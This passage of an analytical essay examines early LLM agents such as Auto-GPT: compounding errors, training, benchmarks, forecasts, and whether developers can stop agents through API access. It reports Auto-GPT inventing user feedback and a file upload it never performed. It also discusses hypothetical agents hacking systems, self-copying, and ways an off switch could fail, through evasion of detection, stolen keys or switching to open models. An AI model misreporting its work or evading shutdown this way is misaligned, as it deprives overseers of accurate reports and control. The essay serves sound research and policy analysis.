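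Herd's later review of his own post supports the same conclusion. Writing after companies had begun to train models specifically for reasoning, he said progress had been somewhat slower than he expected. Models had been worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had assumed, and they improved only with that training. Agents had also struggled to read web pages until they could use models with vision. Hobbyists had spent much time writing code to work around the web page problem, but the lasting solutions to both problems came from the companies that trained the models. Herd still thought that agents built on language models were likely to be the first dangerous general AI.

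The most direct evidence against the view that wrapper authors decide would be an old wrapper that failed with one model and worked, unchanged, with the next. The view would also be weaker if skilled programmers worked on wrappers for months and got little more out of the same model, or if a developer cut off hobbyists' agents from its model and the hobbyists found no other model good enough to replace it. If most hobbyists respected a public request for restraint, that would undermine Mowshowitz's claim about human nature, though with this many people a few exceptions would be enough to keep agents running. The view would be much stronger if a developer tried to keep its model from acting as an agent and amateurs still got useful, sustained work out of it.

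## The view that the model developer decides, through training and access

Anyone with an API key could start Auto-GPT without asking OpenAI, but they had to use GPT-4 as the company had trained it, and the agent could not complete a step if OpenAI refused its requests to the model. This supports two separate arguments that control stayed with the model developer. The argument from training is that a program like Auto-GPT can prompt a model to work alone but cannot give it the ability to stay on task. The argument from access is that the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can stop the agent. Only the argument from training applies to a company that lets anyone download its model, because it still decides how to train the model but cannot cut off its users.

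### The arithmetic of compounding error

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the whole job, its chance of completing a job of *n* steps is *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job about one time in three and a 50-step job about one time in thirteen. To finish the 50-step job nine times in ten, it must get each step right 99.8% of the time, making roughly one error in 475 steps instead of one in 20.

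This would explain why GPT-4 seemed much more capable in a chat window than in a loop. In a chat, a person reads each reply and can ignore a bad one or ask again. In continuous mode, Auto-GPT built each step on the last one with nobody checking. The problem persisted after 2023. Fortune (2025) quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, comparing a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps to compound interest. By the formula, such a plan has less than one chance in a billion trillion of finishing without an error.

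The same arithmetic makes small improvements in a model very valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to give the longest job *H* that an agent completes with probability *s*:

```
H  =  ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5:   p = 0.95    H = about 14 steps
               p = 0.99    H = about 69 steps
               p = 0.998   H = about 346 steps
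```

Chat users would hardly notice if a model's accuracy on each step rose from 95% to 99%, but the longest job an agent could finish in half its attempts would become five times as long. A developer that releases a slightly more accurate model therefore lets every agent built on it complete longer jobs.

Wrapper authors can change the other number in the formula by giving the agent shorter jobs or having a person check the work partway through. Mowshowitz predicted in *On AutoGPT* that for a while the most successful agents would be "less universal, less auto, and more bounded", with a set of tricks known to work and frequent manual checks. These limits would make the agents more useful but less autonomous.

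### Errors that spread and errors that agents repair

The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of success regardless of earlier steps, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopted these assumptions for illustration and noted that the computer scientist Yann LeCun had made similar ones in 2023. Auto-GPT's weather run fit neither assumption. The wasted steps came in one unbroken series after four good ones, which suggests that the chance of success did depend on earlier steps. The model also repaired at least one error, when it sent a badly formatted reply at step 7 and corrected it at step 8.

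An agent that can fix its own errors is much more likely to finish a long task. If it makes an error in 5% of steps but catches and fixes 80% of those errors, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%. To reach 90%, it would have to fix about 96% of its errors.

Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words paired with numbers. Each turn, the model received one word, and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers then varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, and found that models were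 less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more errors. Increasing model size reduced the effect of a long record, but not the effect of errors in it.

Auto-GPT sent the model its own history at every step, so a failed attempt stayed in the prompt and may have made the next failure more likely. This is an inference from an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which used later models and a much simpler task. If it holds, the wrapper was partly at fault, because removing the earlier turns reduced the effect of the models' past mistakes, and any wrapper author can make that change. Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

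A wrapper can also correct errors by voting. If it asks a 95%-accurate model the same question three times and takes the majority answer, accuracy rises to about 99.3%, provided the errors are independent, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises to about 70%. Five votes raise that chance to 94% but cost five times as much as a single answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system, MAKER, that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, by taking a vote among the model's answers for each move. The puzzle suits this method because each step is small and has one correct answer, whereas a goal like "Grow my Twitter following" can't be divided into such steps. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly even on their running total.

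Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the simple formula to results from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and had AI agents attempt the same ones. Ord found that a constant risk of failure for each minute the task takes a person fitted the agents' results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. Each agent then has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, it was 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

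In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later abandoned the constant rate and concluded that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and agents keep succeeding at the easy ones at lengths where they fail almost all the hard ones, so overall success declines slowly even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. In one METR dataset, such attempts by five leading models counted against a falling risk, but only under assumptions that the data could not test.

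Other studies support the formula as a rough guide. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used 10,664 runs to compare three possible shapes of decline across 36 combinations of model and task. The compounding formula fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, success fell more suddenly, and some strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not a confirmed law. According to the survey, a run often either goes well or goes badly off course, and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

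Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of repeated runs in METR's data. In 83% of cases, an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An agent that fails the same task every time probably can't do some part of it, rather than being unlucky at one of many steps. This weakens the arithmetic but supports the argument from training, because restarting the agent wouldn't help. The problem could still be in the wrapper, as with Auto-GPT's misleadingly named command for evaluating code.

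### Constantin's argument that the models lacked something

The arithmetic does not explain why a model's accuracy is low. Sarah Constantin offered an explanation in a 2023 essay on why she was not an AI "doomer". She thought a powerful AI that pursued its own goals would threaten humanity's existence, and that people would probably be unable to stop it once it was built. But she did not expect anyone to build one in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s either. According to *On AutoGPT*, which summarises the essay, she thought programs like Auto-GPT were at best a poor imitation of such an agent because language models lacked two things.

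One was a causal model, an understanding of what would happen if the agent did one thing rather than another. Constantin argued that acting towards a goal requires this, and that knowing which events tend to occur together is not enough. The other was what she called goal robustness across ontologies, where an ontology is a way of dividing the world into things and kinds of things. A person who wants to win at chess still wants to win when the board is on a screen instead of a table, but a chess program trained on one representation of the game generally cannot use its knowledge in another. An agent whose goal was this fragile would lose track of it whenever its picture of the situation changed.

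If she was right, no arrangement of prompts could have made GPT-4 a real agent, and hobbyists could only wait for a different kind of model. Mowshowitz agreed that Auto-GPT lacked robust goals and thought this might be a fatal weakness. But he expected wrappers to supply goals about as robust as those of humans, after the whole internet had tinkered with the problem for years. He thought causal understanding would come without special effort as developers built models that represented the world better.

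Readers of the essay also disagreed about the chess example. One pointed out that it is easy to connect a chess program to a separate program that reads pictures of boards. Another replied that this makes two AI systems with code to translate between them, while the chess program has learned nothing. The disagreement applies to Auto-GPT too, since its wrapper kept the goal by copying it into every prompt. In the weather run, the model had its goals in every prompt but still never inferred that its chosen command would not run the code. That looks like the failure of causal reasoning that Constantin described, though a single run is weak evidence about what a model can understand.

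Another reader suggested that AI systems could learn about cause and effect by playing video games, where they can try something and see what happens. Developers later trained language models in a broadly similar way.

### Training models to finish tasks

GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting text. OpenAI then adjusted it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For GPT-4, the scores reflected which answers people preferred. They did not reward the model for noticing at step 30 that step 12 had gone wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, by Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, makes this point about models trained to follow instructions. These models could react when software returned an error, but they had not been trained in the software they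 were supposed to operate. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent in that software.

In 2023 many people expected a bigger model to fix the agents' failures. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes a wide assumption that OpenAI would repeat its GPT-4 strategy with a much larger model. From late 2024, developers put more effort into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Karpathy, an early admirer of Auto-GPT, later explained in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that this training leads models to learn by themselves to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they solve it. He added that it improved ability so much for the money that it took up computing power meant for the older kind of training.

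The resulting models, often called reasoning or "thinking" models, write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In the running-total experiment, Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did just as well at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of the same model, managed more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

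Records of agent runs show a similar change. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model was markedly better at adapting to its mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had already failed, as it did in the weather run.

This is good evidence that changes in the models mattered, but it does not show that reinforcement learning accounts for all of the improvement, because the later model in METR's comparison probably differed from GPT-4 in other ways too. Sinha and colleagues gave two possible reasons why thinking models ignored their earlier mistakes. Training may have directed the models towards completing the task instead of continuing the text in front of them. Or the system may have helped by removing the reasoning from earlier turns, which a wrapper can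 also do. Asking an ordinary model to reason before answering also let it do many more additions. Auto-GPT already asked for this reasoning in its "reasoning" and "plan" fields, so Richards had found part of the remedy without access to the model.

Herd's later explanation for the models' weak step-by-step reasoning fits this account. He argued that people rarely write down every step of their thinking, so models learned little about it from ordinary text. He had also expected companies to be more enthusiastic about building agents and less so about building better models. If he was right, progress depended on the developers' priorities as well as on technical difficulty.

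Hobbyists could not train GPT-4 in this way, but the method spread beyond one company. In a talk published by AI Engineer in early 2025, Will Brown said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1 with the first paper that really explained how to build a model like o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Training still determined what an agent could do, but more organisations now knew how to do this training, and some gave away the models they produced.

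### The API as an off switch

The argument from access does not depend on how capable the model is. In the spring of 2023, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, imagined a later Auto-GPT that broke into a supercomputer or tricked a company's IT staff in pursuit of some other goal. It might also obtain more API keys and start copies of itself. But each copy would still need OpenAI's model to choose its next action, so OpenAI could stop them all by refusing their calls. To get round this, the agent would have to break into OpenAI itself. If the agent ran on an open model, no single company could stop it this way.

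The technical claim is correct. An Auto-GPT user's computer held the goals, the saved files and the code that carried out commands, but nothing on it could produce the next command. A refusal would therefore take effect at the next step, and it would be much harder to avoid than a safety feature in the wrapper, which any user could delete from their own copy. But the switch would stop a dangerous agent in practice only if four conditions hold.

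**The company has to notice the agent.** OpenAI received text and could not see what happened on the user's computer. Auto-GPT was easy to recognise in its original form because each call contained the same long instructions, the list of commands and the user's goals. But a user could reword all of this, and a request from BabyAGI looked much like one from a person who wanted help with a to-do list. The number of calls would not have revealed an agent either, because a program taking a step every half-minute makes two main requests a minute, far below GPT-4's default limit of 200. Many harmful jobs also consist largely of harmless steps, such as searching the web and saving notes.

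**The developer has to know whose calls to refuse.** An API key identifies a paying customer, who may not be the person running the agent. If someone stole a key, for instance through a malicious plugin, the thief's agent would appear under the victim's name. If a website runs agents for its visitors and sends all their calls through one key, blocking that key stops every visitor's agent. A banned user could also try to open another account.

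**The developer has to be willing to act.** OpenAI charged for each call, so it earned as much from an agent stuck in a loop as from one making progress. Strict enforcement would also have disrupted thousands of harmless experiments by programmers the company wanted as customers. OpenAI would probably act despite these concerns in a clear emergency, such as the one the commenter imagined, but it might not if an agent only looked suspicious.

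**No other model can be good enough to replace it.** The goals and files remain on the user's computer after a ban, so the user can connect the wrapper to another model. If free, open models caught up with GPT-4, as the investor Nathan Benaich thought possible, OpenAI's refusal would only make a user switch models, and no company could refuse calls to a model on the user's own computer. But Benaich also told Kahn that models might not all be equally good for this. He said much would depend on what agents were suited to and how robust they were across the many unusual tasks people would give them.

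His doubt still had some force in 2026. According to a commentary on PodRocket, a podcast site, no open model had matched what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do in the programming agent Claude Code five or six months after December 2025. This is one observer's opinion, but it suggests that a leading developer could still withhold capabilities that users could not get for free.

The replacement, however, only has to be good enough for the job. A ban could stop an agent that needs abilities only one or two companies sell, but only until an open model caught up. It would do little against an agent that writes spam or searches for badly protected passwords, because a weaker model can do that work.

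## The view that it was better for weak agents to spread early

Mowshowitz thought that nobody could stop people from turning language models into agents, and that the agents of 2023 were weak. He therefore concluded that the hobbyists' rush to build them was good, and he wrote in *On AutoGPT* that he had grown more confident of this. He thought it would help with both smaller dangers, such as malware, and the danger that AI might one day destroy humanity.

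### The agent overhang

He starts from the agent overhang, the gap between what models could do in a well-built agent and what existing agents can do. The gap grows as long as models improve faster than the programs around them. When someone then works out how to build a good agent, highly capable agents appear suddenly, and the world has to deal with them without having practiced on weaker ones.

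If people instead build agents as soon as they can, each new model adds only a little to what agents could already do. The first accidents involve programs too weak to cause much damage, and people can see what went wrong and correct it before the next model arrives. Mowshowitz called this Plan B because he considered Plan A, not building agents at all, already lost. In *AI 6 Agents of Change*, a slightly earlier newsletter, he wrote that people needed about two weeks to turn a new model into an agent using some Python code, loops and a database. He thought early agents were better even if he had underestimated the danger, because if GPT-4 in a loop could already threaten humanity, an immediate close call would probably be the only hope of survival.

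He also wanted people to run deliberate experiments. In one, an agent in an online game would have the goal of collecting as much gold as possible and some means of gaining power, such as buying extra accounts with the gold. The experimenters would see whether it took over the game world. He warned that the test would not be entirely safe with a much stronger AI, which could affect the world outside the game by talking to human players.

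Mowshowitz credited the idea of an overhang to Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, but Ladish disagreed that people should hurry to build agents. In *The Agency Overhang* (2023) he argued that the way to limit the overhang was to stop training more powerful models. He proposed that researchers then study agents built on GPT-3 until they understood them well, and move slowly to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, working under tight security and keeping their results on agents' abilities private. Ladish thought GPT-4 already surpassed people in several important ways, and that letting random members of the public experiment with agents built on it was "really dumb".

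The two men disagreed about whether GPT-4 was weak enough to be safe in anyone's hands, and about whether anyone could hold models at their current level. Auto-GPT's record supports Mowshowitz on the first point, since an agent that gets stuck subtracting 9 from 12 poses little threat. Developers also kept training stronger models, so Ladish's alternative was never tried. Ladish was right, however, that people were designing wrappers to work with any model, so hobbyists could use what they learned from building agents on a weak model to build them on a strong one.

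An early start does not guarantee gradual progress either. According to Second Thoughts, the programming agent Claude Code became good enough to use without reading the code it wrote only when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. People had been building agents for more than two years by then.

The argument also holds only if people notice the warnings from weak agents and act on them, and if what they learn from tinkering outweighs how much it speeds up progress.

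### A small accident as a warning

Some people hoped that an accident would prompt governments to act. In a reply to Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, the commenter who had imagined OpenAI cutting off a rogue Auto-GPT argued that such a limited disaster might lead governments to take the risk of human extinction more seriously. The commenter feared that with other kinds of AI, the first disaster might end the world. Mowshowitz expected a "warning shot" reasonably soon, from programs like Auto-GPT or from people who gave language models access to their accounts.

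This hope depends on an accident bad enough to make politicians act but small enough for everyone to survive, and nobody can arrange that in advance. Another commenter thought that only real harm would lead to a law against giving an agent the goal of destroying humanity, as somebody had done with ChaosGPT. Until then, the commenter expected late-night shows to ridicule any politician who proposed one.

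Agents that fail harmlessly can even reassure people. Herd wrote that ChaosGPT gave him his first visceral fear of AI destroying humanity, and he expected public opinion to shift as people watched agents think. But a commenter who had seen the ChaosGPT video came away less worried, because the program meandered and made no progress toward its goal. Both reactions made sense, since the goal was terrible but the program had almost no ability to pursue it.

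Mowshowitz suggested that people say beforehand what would alarm them. Amjad Masad, head of the programming company Replit, had called making money the ultimate test of an agent, and Mowshowitz asked whether anyone would commit to worrying about extinction if an agent passed it. One reader replied that it would depend on the method. The reader would be only a little alarmed by an agent that was good at spotting price differences, but hugely alarmed by one that planted a false story in the Wall Street Journal and made $100 million from the resulting trades.

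Mowshowitz himself doubted that warnings would change much. He predicted that safety testers would find something in a GPT-5-level model that everyone involved would previously have called a reason not to release it. The same people would then announce some safeguards, loosen their criteria and release the model anyway. If he was right, his case for early agents is much weaker, because warnings help only if people act on them.

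Events in 2026 suggest that people notice a danger more easily than they change their behaviour. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68* reported that observers saw troubling patterns on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, almost as soon as it opened. Yet OpenClaw, the software behind those agents, gained 60,000 stars, GitHub's marks of approval, in 72 hours, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. Practice Source's *When Bots Start Building Their Own Communities* quotes Willison calling OpenClaw his favourite candidate for the "most likely Challenger disaster" in agent security. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after earlier flights had survived damage to the type of seal that then failed. Willison was warning about the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a risk because it hasn't yet led to disaster. Small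 accidents with weak agents could encourage people to accept the risk instead of becoming more cautious.

*Moltbook and the AI Alignment Problem* also made the overhang argument again in 2026, describing it as a good time to work out how communities of agents should behave, while AI was "comparatively weak". Mowshowitz had made much the same case about GPT-4, which was far weaker than the models of 2026. Each generation of models will look weak beside the next, so the argument can justify spreading agents indefinitely unless people agree beforehand on what would be a reason to stop.

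### Whether tinkering speeds progress more than it teaches

Herd called the ease of turning models into agents "terrible news for capabilities", because he expected AI to become more powerful faster, leaving less time to make it safe. Others objected that agents had arrived before the research needed to control them. Public tinkering could make this worse by attracting programmers and investors, who would put effort and money into making agents work whether or not anyone learned to make them safe.

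In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, which tested models for dangerous abilities, tried to estimate how much improving agents early would slow AI progress later. He reasoned that if companies spent billions on larger models and only millions on agents, a small extra investment in agents could later produce a large jump. If hobbyists found the easy improvements early, fewer would be left to contribute to that jump. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by about half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

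Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more valuable time will be later. If *r* is the number of days regained, the condition is:

```
r × (value of a later day)  >  value of a day now

r = 0.9:   a later day must be worth more than 1.1 days now
r = 0.5:   a later day must be worth more than 2 days now
r = 0:     the trade never pays
```

Christiano thought time later on was much more valuable than time early on, partly because more people study the risks as they become concrete. Even so, he concluded only tentatively that better agents were good on net, and he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding them up as a way to improve safety. He was much more confident that it was good to publish what agents could and could not do. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about AI's abilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

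One commenter objected that practice with agents now would make people better at building powerful ones later, so the overhang would shrink but people would exploit each new model faster. A similar dispute followed *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* (2024), which suggested speeding up research on agents and slowing work on models that only make plans for people. One reply argued that nobody can lead the way towards dangerous AI and expect everyone else to stop when they do.

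Another of Christiano's readers thought that if people were about to build something like ChaosGPT anyway, it was clearly good to test it under controlled conditions, but not obviously good to build a better version or to build it much sooner. Companies were already working on agents, so the hobbyists probably brought the idea forward by months at most, though they may have drawn in more people than a company's product would have.

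People did learn some things from these programs. One person who tried both for a few days was surprised that they went off track even when writing blog posts from a list, and had underestimated how much an ordinary chat depends on the user's constant corrections. Another reader of Christiano's essay noted that programs like AgentGPT seemed to have blindsided many people concerned about AI safety. Those people learned that chatbots would be turned into agents while agents were still too weak to do much harm.

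Lessons from wrappers less clearly apply to later agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), favoured agents like these because their goals are stored in plain language that people can read. A critic of Christiano's essay responded to a similar argument by saying that developers would soon train models on long tasks from start to finish, and that such agents would be harder to inspect. Developers later relied heavily on this kind of training, so some of what hobbyists learned probably went out of date. That also limits how much their tinkering can have sped up progress.

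Nobody has measured either effect. The closest thing to a test is Herd's prediction that the internet would be full of bots "thinking" and acting within a year. A later commenter on his post wrote that this had not happened, "at least not obviously", so the craze evidently did not cause the immediate surge that Herd feared.

### Mowshowitz's forecasts of April 2023

Mowshowitz ended *On AutoGPT* with a long list of predictions. He apologised for mostly leaving out dates and expected many of the predictions to look silly by the end of May. Only one of the predictions below had a deadline.

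| Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| In the short term, agents stay severely limited and cause no string of major incidents or achievements | Borne out |
| For a while, the most successful agents have narrow goals and methods | Borne out |
| Prompt injection is a major problem for agents | Borne out |
| People who ignore prompt injection will probably regret it | Undecided |
| Microsoft and Google keep a human in the loop "for a good while" | Borne out for 2023, undecided after that |
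| People widely use at least one agent that nobody should have released so widely | Borne out |
| By the end of 2023, agents are loose on the internet and nobody can shut them down | Wrong, on indirect evidence |

Mowshowitz had guessed that economically important effects would begin with a model like GPT-4.5 or, if that took a long time, in about a year. A year was too soon, since *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) still described widespread use of highly capable agents as a future possibility. It called the agents of the time "somewhat rudimentary", though they were improving quickly.

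**Bounded uses.** A commenter on *Rating my AI Predictions*, a forecaster's review of predictions for 2023, reported that You.com had an agent that ran Python code and worked pretty well, and that OpenAI had one for the mathematics software Mathematica. Both ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, with limited resources. A commenter on Christiano's essay said that Voyager, an agent built only to play Minecraft, did much better than Auto-GPT.

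In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The danger remained in February 2026, when Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security firm CrowdStrike, told the newsletter Big Technology that one "poisoned prompt" could spread through a swarm of agents in seconds. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of OpenClaw, warned more generally that greater autonomy and access can turn small mistakes into irreversible actions. These sources show that users were exposed, but not how many came to regret it, so the second part of the forecast remains undecided.

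Mowshowitz expected that for "a good while" Microsoft's and Google's products would propose actions and leave the decision to a person. *Rating my AI Predictions* counts as correct a forecast, made with 90% confidence, that no public product meant to spend a user's money would appear by the end of 2023. A commenter knew of a company that had considered building such a product and quickly decided that the models were too unreliable. Mowshowitz never defined "a good while", so his forecast is hard to score for years after 2023.

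He also predicted that economic pressure to give agents more authority would grow. Ahead of an OpenAI agent planned for early 2025, Scientific American reported that developers were promoting agents under pressure to show returns on multibillion-dollar investments. By early 2026, according to United Nations University, OpenClaw could send emails and run commands while its user slept.

OpenClaw also fits this forecast. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* (2026) called the software unsafe to use without serious technical expertise and oversight, which many of its users presumably lacked.

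**Agents nobody could shut down.** The forecast was about "agent GPTs", and OpenAI could still cut off any agent that ran on GPT-4. There is also no sign that an agent running on an open model escaped human control in 2023. More than two years after the deadline, the article in Big Technology still described agents escaping human restraint as a future possibility.

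## Why the agents failed, and how much a wrapper can add

Users of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI soon described most of the ways the programs failed, but a single failed run rarely shows whether the wrapper or the model was at fault. To separate the two, researchers since 2023 have tested several models in one wrapper and one model in several wrappers.

### What went wrong in ordinary use

A reporter for the computing website Tom's Hardware tried both programs over a couple of weeks and could not find one practical job that either did well. The best Auto-GPT session produced a three-page website for an imaginary design firm, after about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. The reporter had asked for a privacy policy saying that the firm collected no user data, but the policy listed names, addresses and browsing behaviour among the data it might collect. The home page also included praise for a team of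 experienced developers that the model had made up.

Delegation might explain the contradiction. The main model had planned to have a second agent write the web pages, and such an agent receives only what the main model passes on. If the main model left out the line about user data, the second agent would probably have written an ordinary privacy policy, which would list such data. Forgetting does not explain the contradiction, because Auto-GPT put the user's goals in every prompt to the main model.

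BabyAGI had a simpler memory problem. The reporter asked it for five guides to Windows 11. It listed some topics and wrote the first guide, but then it replaced the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. The design makes this likely because, in LangChain's version of the loop, the call that creates new tasks doesn't receive a list of the finished ones. The program also didn't count how many guides it had finished. A programmer could have added a counter and a list of finished titles in a few lines of code.

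Auto-GPT also treated imaginary events as real. While working on a Windows tutorial, the model proposed testing the draft on a sample group of users. The reporter approved, curious how it would find any. About ten seconds later, the model wrote that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", although the text had barely changed. During the website job, it discussed uploading the files to a server, and its next thought referred to the success of the transfer, though it had no password for the server and apparently no command for uploading. The model invented these events, but the wrapper made the problem worse by copying each reply into the history, where the model could take it for fact at the next step.

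Another kind of failure came largely from the way the wrapper read web pages. Dan Corin's *Auto-GPT* (2023) logs several runs from his third attempt to get some use out of the program. He asked for recipes for a dinner party. The main model found a suitable article and sent the page-reading call a question about which appetizers were easy to prepare and could be made in advance. The article did not answer that exact question, so the call returned nothing useful, and the recipes on the page never reached the main model. Corin then asked for just one simple, healthy recipe. The program searched the same site several times before recommending a Tuscan vegetable soup, with a link that did not work.

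In another of Corin's runs, about investments, the program repeatedly tried to download the same Forbes article, even after he told it to look for mutual funds instead. He restarted it with the same goals. The new plan began with analysing his current portfolio, but the command was to do nothing. When he asked for some stocks worth buying, the model returned the same five-point plan, word for word, and again did nothing.

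Perhaps the model needed information about what he owned, but it had no command for asking him. Tom's Hardware considered this the biggest problem with both programs, because a person hired to build a website would have asked questions. A wrapper author could easily have added a command for asking the user, but the model might not have used it, since the reporter had never seen a chatbot ask what its user wanted. Corin's typed corrections also show that a way to get input from the user was not enough by itself.

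Tom's Hardware expected the agents to improve when the models did, because the agents only chained together answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Corin thought either better models or a different design might help. Both views are reasonable given these runs.

### Four models in the same wrapper

In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) kept the wrapper fixed and changed the model. They adapted Auto-GPT to two simulated environments, WebShop and ALFWorld, and ran it on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and the open model Vicuna. WebShop simulates an online shop with more than a million products from Amazon. The agent receives a request, such as one for a faux leather folding storage box of certain dimensions, and succeeds only if it buys a product that matches the request in every respect, including price. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as heating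 a mug and putting it on the countertop.

For comparison, the researchers included small models that other researchers had trained for each environment on examples of successful behaviour.

| Model | WebShop, 50 tasks | ALFWorld, 134 games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Auto-GPT | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude in Auto-GPT | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 in Auto-GPT | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna in Auto-GPT | 0% | 0% |
| Small specialised model, without Auto-GPT | 22.7% | 30.6% |

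The ALFWorld result is strong evidence that the model mattered, because GPT-4 won about six times as many games as GPT-3.5 with the same prompts and the same loop. Yang and colleagues noticed that the weaker models struggled with knowledge that the instructions left unstated, such as how to heat a mug. The WebShop result is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by only six tasks out of 50. Vicuna scored zero because it could not reply in the format that the wrapper required, so a hobbyist in June 2023 could not have used it to escape OpenAI's prices and rules.

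With GPT-4, Auto-GPT did better than the specialised models, narrowly in the shop and clearly in the game. Both tasks had a short list of possible actions and an exact goal, whereas hobbyists mostly gave Auto-GPT open-ended goals and access to the whole internet.

The same study tested two changes that any wrapper author could have made. The first was adding one to three examples of each tool in use, which significantly improved on the poor results from descriptions alone. The second was having the small specialised model suggest actions, which Auto-GPT passed to the main model as advice. With five suggestions per step, GPT-4's score in the shop rose from 24% to 32%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 12% to 23%, almost level with GPT-4 on its own. In ALFWorld, a single suggestion raised GPT-4's score by only three points, and GPT-3.5's fell from 7.5% to 3%. A better wrapper could therefore make up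 for a weaker model in the shop but not in ALFWorld, and even in the shop it needed help from another trained model.

### GPT-4 with and without Auto-GPT

The reverse experiment keeps the same model and changes the wrapper around it. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious, because answering them takes several steps. One question is how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. Each question has one short answer that a program can check. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, Level 2 roughly five to ten, and Level 3 may take any number.

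One of the six researchers worked at AutoGPT, so the team had no obvious reason to make the program look bad. They compared it with plain GPT-4 and with GPT-4 using plugins, which were tools that ChatGPT offered at the time for tasks such as browsing and calculation. GPT-4 with plugins had one large advantage, because a person picked suitable plugins for each question.

| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Minutes per Level 1 question |
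|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 in Auto-GPT | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

These percentages come to about 22 correct answers for Auto-GPT, 20 for GPT-4 alone and 68 for GPT-4 with plugins. Adding a loop, a web browser and a memory to GPT-4 therefore produced about two more correct answers out of 466. On Level 2, where taking many steps should have helped most, Auto-GPT got one question right and did worse than GPT-4 alone, which could not look anything up. Auto-GPT also took longer to answer than a person did.

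Mialon and colleagues suspected that the fault lay in how Auto-GPT used GPT-4, including its prompt and text-generation settings, and called for a new test. The plugin score supports them, since GPT-4 answered three times as many questions when somebody gave it the right tools. But part of that gain came from the person's choice of tools, which an agent has to make for itself. The models compared were also not quite identical, because OpenAI had separate versions of GPT-4 that supported plugins.

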